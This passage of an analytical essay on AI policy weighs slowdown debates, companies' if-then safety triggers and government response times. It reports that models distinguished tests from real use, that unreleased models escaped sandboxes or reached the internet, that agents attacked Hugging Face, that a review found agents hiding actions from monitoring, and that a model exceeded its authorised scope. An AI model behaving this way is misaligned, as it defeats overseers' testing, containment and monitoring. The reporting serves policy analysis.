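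Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the annual income of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the income of one that earns $20 million. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would leave it to a regulator to define that line, so nobody can yet say how many small companies the rules would affect. Ya Libnan notes that some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Extending the rules to those models would worsen the problem Sacks raises.

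People on each side of the debate over slowing AI development suspect the other's motives. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the leading AI companies because each new model costs them more to develop. Jensen Huang, who rejects a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips companies use to train models. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because capture usually happens over years and in private, while this dispute is public. None of this settles whether slowing down would reduce the risk.

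Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Huamani and Chan report that the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Competition with China is the hardest objection for supporters of a slowdown to answer, because a pause in one country may only change which country builds a very powerful system first. But racing also relies on a forecast that the first country to build such a system will be able to control it.

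### What happened when companies reached their triggers

Several AI companies have adopted "if-then" commitments, promising certain safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous capability. These commitments work only if the condition is set beforehand, people can tell when a model has met it, and the company then does what it promised.

It is difficult to tell whether a model has met a condition. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test. In a statement published by AAP, a commentator on the report complains that quantitative benchmarks for managing AI risk are limited.

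RAND's own examples show that triggers can easily be ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of AI in 2026 that a system converted Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Whether this was a "multiweek" project depends on whether one counts the time the system took or the time human programmers would have needed, which is probably much longer. Whether the system did it "autonomously" depends on how much human help is allowed. Checking the other trigger, the automation of half of AI research, requires records that the companies keep private. Sarma and colleagues add that even a rapid rise in automation might be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

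From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change has some force, because if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead. But a pledge that depends on competitors is least reliable under intense competition, which is when a planner would most want it to hold.

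Changing a trigger can be reasonable. The Environment Agency brought forward deadlines in its Thames plan because the sea was rising faster than expected. Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its condition because of other companies' behaviour rather than new evidence that pausing was unnecessary.

OpenAI had defined its Critical level for cybersecurity in advance. Roughly, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such a model requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra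 to selected organisations, but limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

This trigger worked in part. It existed beforehand, and OpenAI took precautions before it was certain that Astra had reached the specified capability level, a sensible approach when a capability is hard to measure. But OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra had reached that level and whether the safeguards were good enough.

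*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

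In that interval, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Fixing flaws found this way is a more useful condition for restarting than a fixed number of days, because it tests the safeguards directly. But outsiders had limited means of checking whether OpenAI had met it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found, in a review earlier that year, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

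OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company could turn such a test into a proper trigger by announcing beforehand the failure rate that would stop a release.

In November Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger security and closer alignment with human values first, and he warned that it would wait longer if its progress did not satisfy him. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so this pause depends on a standard that the company set and will judge itself.

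| Case | Condition fixed beforehand? | Measurable? | Acted upon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Yes | Partly, since "adequate" safeguards were a matter of judgement | No known pause before Anthropic dropped it |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Yes | Partly, by OpenAI's own assessment | Yes, with stricter controls, but the release went ahead |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | No specific condition known | Yes, an escape is observable once someone detects it | Yes |
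| GPT-6.1 Astra | No specific limit known | Yes, by testing | Yes, OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic's delay | No | Only by the company's own judgement | Yes |

The companies stopped work mostly because of incidents or their own judgement at the time, not because a published condition required it. The only pledge that plainly required a pause before anything went wrong did not last. These are a few cases from two companies, and much of the information comes from the companies themselves, but they suggest that a company's triggers are weak when it can rewrite them as it gets close to meeting them. Incidents are more persuasive triggers, but they come late. For example, agents had already attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI paused in August.

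Sarma and colleagues warned against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They argued that people cannot specify thresholds well in advance and dispute their importance when a system crosses them. AI systems had already passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy. Supporters of binding rules can answer that such disputes are why people should commit beforehand. A sensible compromise is to require a review but leave its outcome open. If a system crossed the threshold, a named body would have to decide on a response by a set date and publish its reasons if it chose to do nothing.

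### Whether there is time to watch and then respond

Sarma and colleagues write that their method of observing developments and then updating plans may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, because governments may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available. AI systems could also speed up research inside a company long before outsiders noticed any effect on the economy.

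The difficulty is the same as with the wall that takes 20 years to raise. Suppose a government wants a protection in place before AI systems can complete projects that take a person four weeks, or 160 working hours. If METR's task horizon doubles every four months, the table shows how long the horizon will be when work on the protection has to start.

| Time needed to respond | Doublings in that time | Task horizon at which to start |
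|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 year | 3 | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 57 hours |

GPT-5 passed the first of these figures in August 2025, so a government that responds slowly would have missed its trigger. The other two are above METR's 16-hour measuring limit, so faster governments could not yet observe theirs. If the horizon doubled only every 196 days, a government that needs two years to respond could start when the horizon reached about 12 hours, which METR can measure.

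Governments can respond faster to advanced AI if they write emergency plans, legislate the necessary powers and set up support for workers in advance, so that they only have to decide when to use them. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting immediately with whatever takes the least time to finish, but admit that much of this preparation would still come too late on the shortest timelines.

Researchers also recommend more frequent monitoring. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because annual reporting was too slow. Sarma and colleagues imagine monitoring more like that in finance, where analysts combine many signals as they arrive. Genewein and colleagues think tracking the automation of AI research is a modest measure that could have disproportionate benefits. Both kinds of monitoring would need information from inside AI companies,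 which is one reason to want independent evaluators there.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the important changes happen when people put AI to use, and that this happens slowly enough to watch. This is more convincing for jobs than for security, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as one person uses it to do so, or the model does so on its own.

Supporters of a slowdown would instead give governments more time to respond. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait between generations of models lengthened the horizon's doubling time from four months to six. A government that needs two years to respond could then start when the horizon reached 10 hours instead of 2.5, but only if the law imposing the wait had already passed.
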